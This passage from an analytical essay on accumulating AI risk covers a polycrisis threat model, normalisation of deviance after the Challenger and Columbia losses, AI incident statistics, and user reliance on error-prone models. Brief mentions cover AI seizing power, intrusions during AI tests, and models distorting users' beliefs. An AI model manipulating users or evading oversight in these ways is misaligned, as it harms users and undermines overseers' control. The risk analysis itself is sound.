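That second condition is also the least supported part of the argument. Kulveit and colleagues cite states that live off oil revenue and respond less to their citizens. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so the strength of existing institutions seems to matter as well. Oil states also need human officials and soldiers, whom AI might replace, so no past state can fully confirm or refute the argument.

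### Polycrisis

A polycrisis is a set of crises that interact and do more harm together than they would separately. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) breaks the danger into three claims: AI will cause several kinds of harm, interactions between them will make them much worse, and the result will destroy humanity's long-term potential.

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, mainly argues that some harms would weaken society's response to others, as in the backlog example. Inequality can lead to unrest and a weaker state. Repeated emergencies can exhaust institutions, as Covid-19 did when it left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Rich people may be able to buy protection from the harms and lose interest in fixing them. Disinformation makes it harder for everyone else to agree on what is wrong.

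Bales places the threshold at the point where the combined harm causes or amounts to an existential catastrophe, but does not estimate how much harm that would take. A small group might gain lasting control, people might hand most decisions to AI systems with narrow goals, or a weakened society might fail to stop AI from seizing power.

Bales calls these routes speculative, and they are the weakest part of his case. Past crises give some support for the interactions, but none of them permanently ended humanity's prospects. He deliberately examines only how things could go wrong, setting aside, for example, the possibility that AI will help cyber defenders more than attackers. He gives reasons to take a polycrisis seriously but does not estimate how likely one is.

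### How anomalies become the standard

Danger can also build up because people get used to it. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Two rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it. The design did not allow for any damage to these rings, but engineers had found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied the damage, concluded that the seal still had a margin of safety, and accepted the risk. They found more damage after later flights and accepted that too.

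The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. Each anomaly that engineers and managers accepted became part of the standard by which they judged the next. Vaughan found that they had mostly followed NASA's procedures and had not knowingly gambled with lives. The night before the launch, engineers at the booster's manufacturer warned that cold weather might stop the rings from sealing, but their warning was less persuasive because a series of earlier flights had succeeded with damaged rings.

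People came to tolerate more damage over successive flights, even though the rings were new each time and the damage itself did not accumulate. If a committee raises its limit by 20 percent ten times, the final limit is about six times the original.

When Anthropic chose between two versions of Claude Mythos 5, it judged a slightly worse alignment score against its own past results, which can drift, instead of against a fixed requirement. One choice doesn't establish a pattern, but developers run a similar risk when they revise their safety policies as models improve.

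### What the incident counts measure

Reported AI incidents are rising. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), uses figures from the AI Incident Database, where human editors review cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. The database recorded fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects cases automatically from news in several languages. The monitor counted 435 in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025, so the totals depend heavily on the method.

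*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that the yearly figures are severe underestimates and that their rise is a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than they can make it safe. Many incidents probably go unreported. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), a case has to pass six filters to enter a public database, beginning with whether anyone detects the harm and recognises AI as the cause. If each filter let through half of the cases that reached it, fewer than 2 percent would enter the database.

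Under-reporting doesn't explain the rise in reported incidents, though, and the rise doesn't show that AI has become more dangerous, because more people use AI each year and public attention leads to more reports. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, finds that use is growing faster than incidents, which would mean fewer incidents per use. But incidents may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine, as the paper acknowledges, so growing under-reporting could explain part of the apparent improvement. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests dividing incident counts by a measure of use and correcting them for reporting delays and media attention.

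Even a corrected incident count would measure only how fast new harm occurs, while accumulation depends on how much harm remains unrepaired. Incident databases also capture acute events better than cumulative ones, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. A database may record a fake video of a politician, but it probably won't record a gradual loss of trust in all videos.

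### Growing reliance on systems with known errors

ComplexDiscovery's *Stanford's 2026 AI Index Highlights Rapid Growth and Widening Governance Gaps* reports that 88 percent of organisations had adopted AI and 53 percent of the population used generative AI. Stanford HAI reports that 26 leading models had hallucination rates of 22 to 94 percent on one new accuracy benchmark, meaning they often presented false information as fact. Many people therefore use systems with known errors, but these figures do not measure how often everyday answers are wrong or how often users check them.

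Users can act on more wrong answers from a more accurate model if they check it less. Suppose a model is wrong in 10 percent of its answers, and a user checks nine answers in ten and catches every error among them. The user then acts on a wrong answer 1 percent of the time. If a better model is wrong only 4 percent of the time, but the user checks just one answer in ten, the figure rises to 3.6 percent. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a test before launch may show that no single answer can do much harm, but will miss influence that grows as users stop questioning the system.

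In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring such influence. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the model might distort users' beliefs or value judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Even a rate of one in 2,000 would mean 50,000 cases per 100 million conversations.

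In a separate set of conversations that users submitted with feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential for such harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Harm may be accumulating, but Sharma and colleagues caution that the kind of user who gives feedback may have changed. They mostly measured the potential for harm, and did not follow users over time to see whether any harm lasted.

### When visible harm leads to correction

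Small harms may also protect society, because people who see them can fix the cause and be better prepared for the next one. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues, feedback only makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People have resisted disruptive technology, from the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811–1812 to the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths, which makes a single worldwide loss of influence less likely.

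This is a serious gap in both accounts, but resistance does not always correct the problem. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and expects conflict over AI to cause major disruption of its own. Bales accepts that a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation, which might also reduce other harms, but he doubts that greater wariness would make up for society's weaker ability to respond.

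People are most likely to correct a harm when they notice it, can attribute it to a cause and can still reverse it. The intrusions during AI tests eventually met these conditions, and Anthropic improved its monitoring. Common Dreams' *AI Giants Probe 'Tens of Thousands' of Security Incidents* (September 2026) reported a much larger investigation. Parekh's *AI* (2026), summarising an Axios report, says that OpenAI's September pause in training its most capable models was its second since July. If the incidents caused the pause, visible problems restrained a leading developer during a race.

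A correction may fix one fault without changing the habit behind it. After Challenger, NASA stopped shuttle flights for more than two and a half years and redesigned the joint that had failed. In 2003 it lost Columbia after insulating foam damaged the wing at launch. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept the strikes. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) similarly warns that collecting reports of AI incidents does not by itself produce learning or reduce risk.

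Slow harms often fail at least one of the three conditions. While their incomes are rising, people may not notice that they are losing influence. A decline in public trust has so many possible causes that nobody can say how much AI contributed. Lost skills can take years to rebuild, and a developer cannot recall every copy of a model whose weights it has released.

Competition can help correct a harm if customers suffer it and can tell which product caused it, because they can switch to a safer one. It can hinder correction when the harm falls on other people or when customers like what harms them. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave above-average ratings to conversations with more potential for disempowerment, so a company that reduced this potential in its model could lose users to its rivals. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same pressure on companies and states that keep people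 in charge when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. Under that pressure, people could notice a harm, know its cause and be able to reverse it, but still not act until a rule binds all the competitors.
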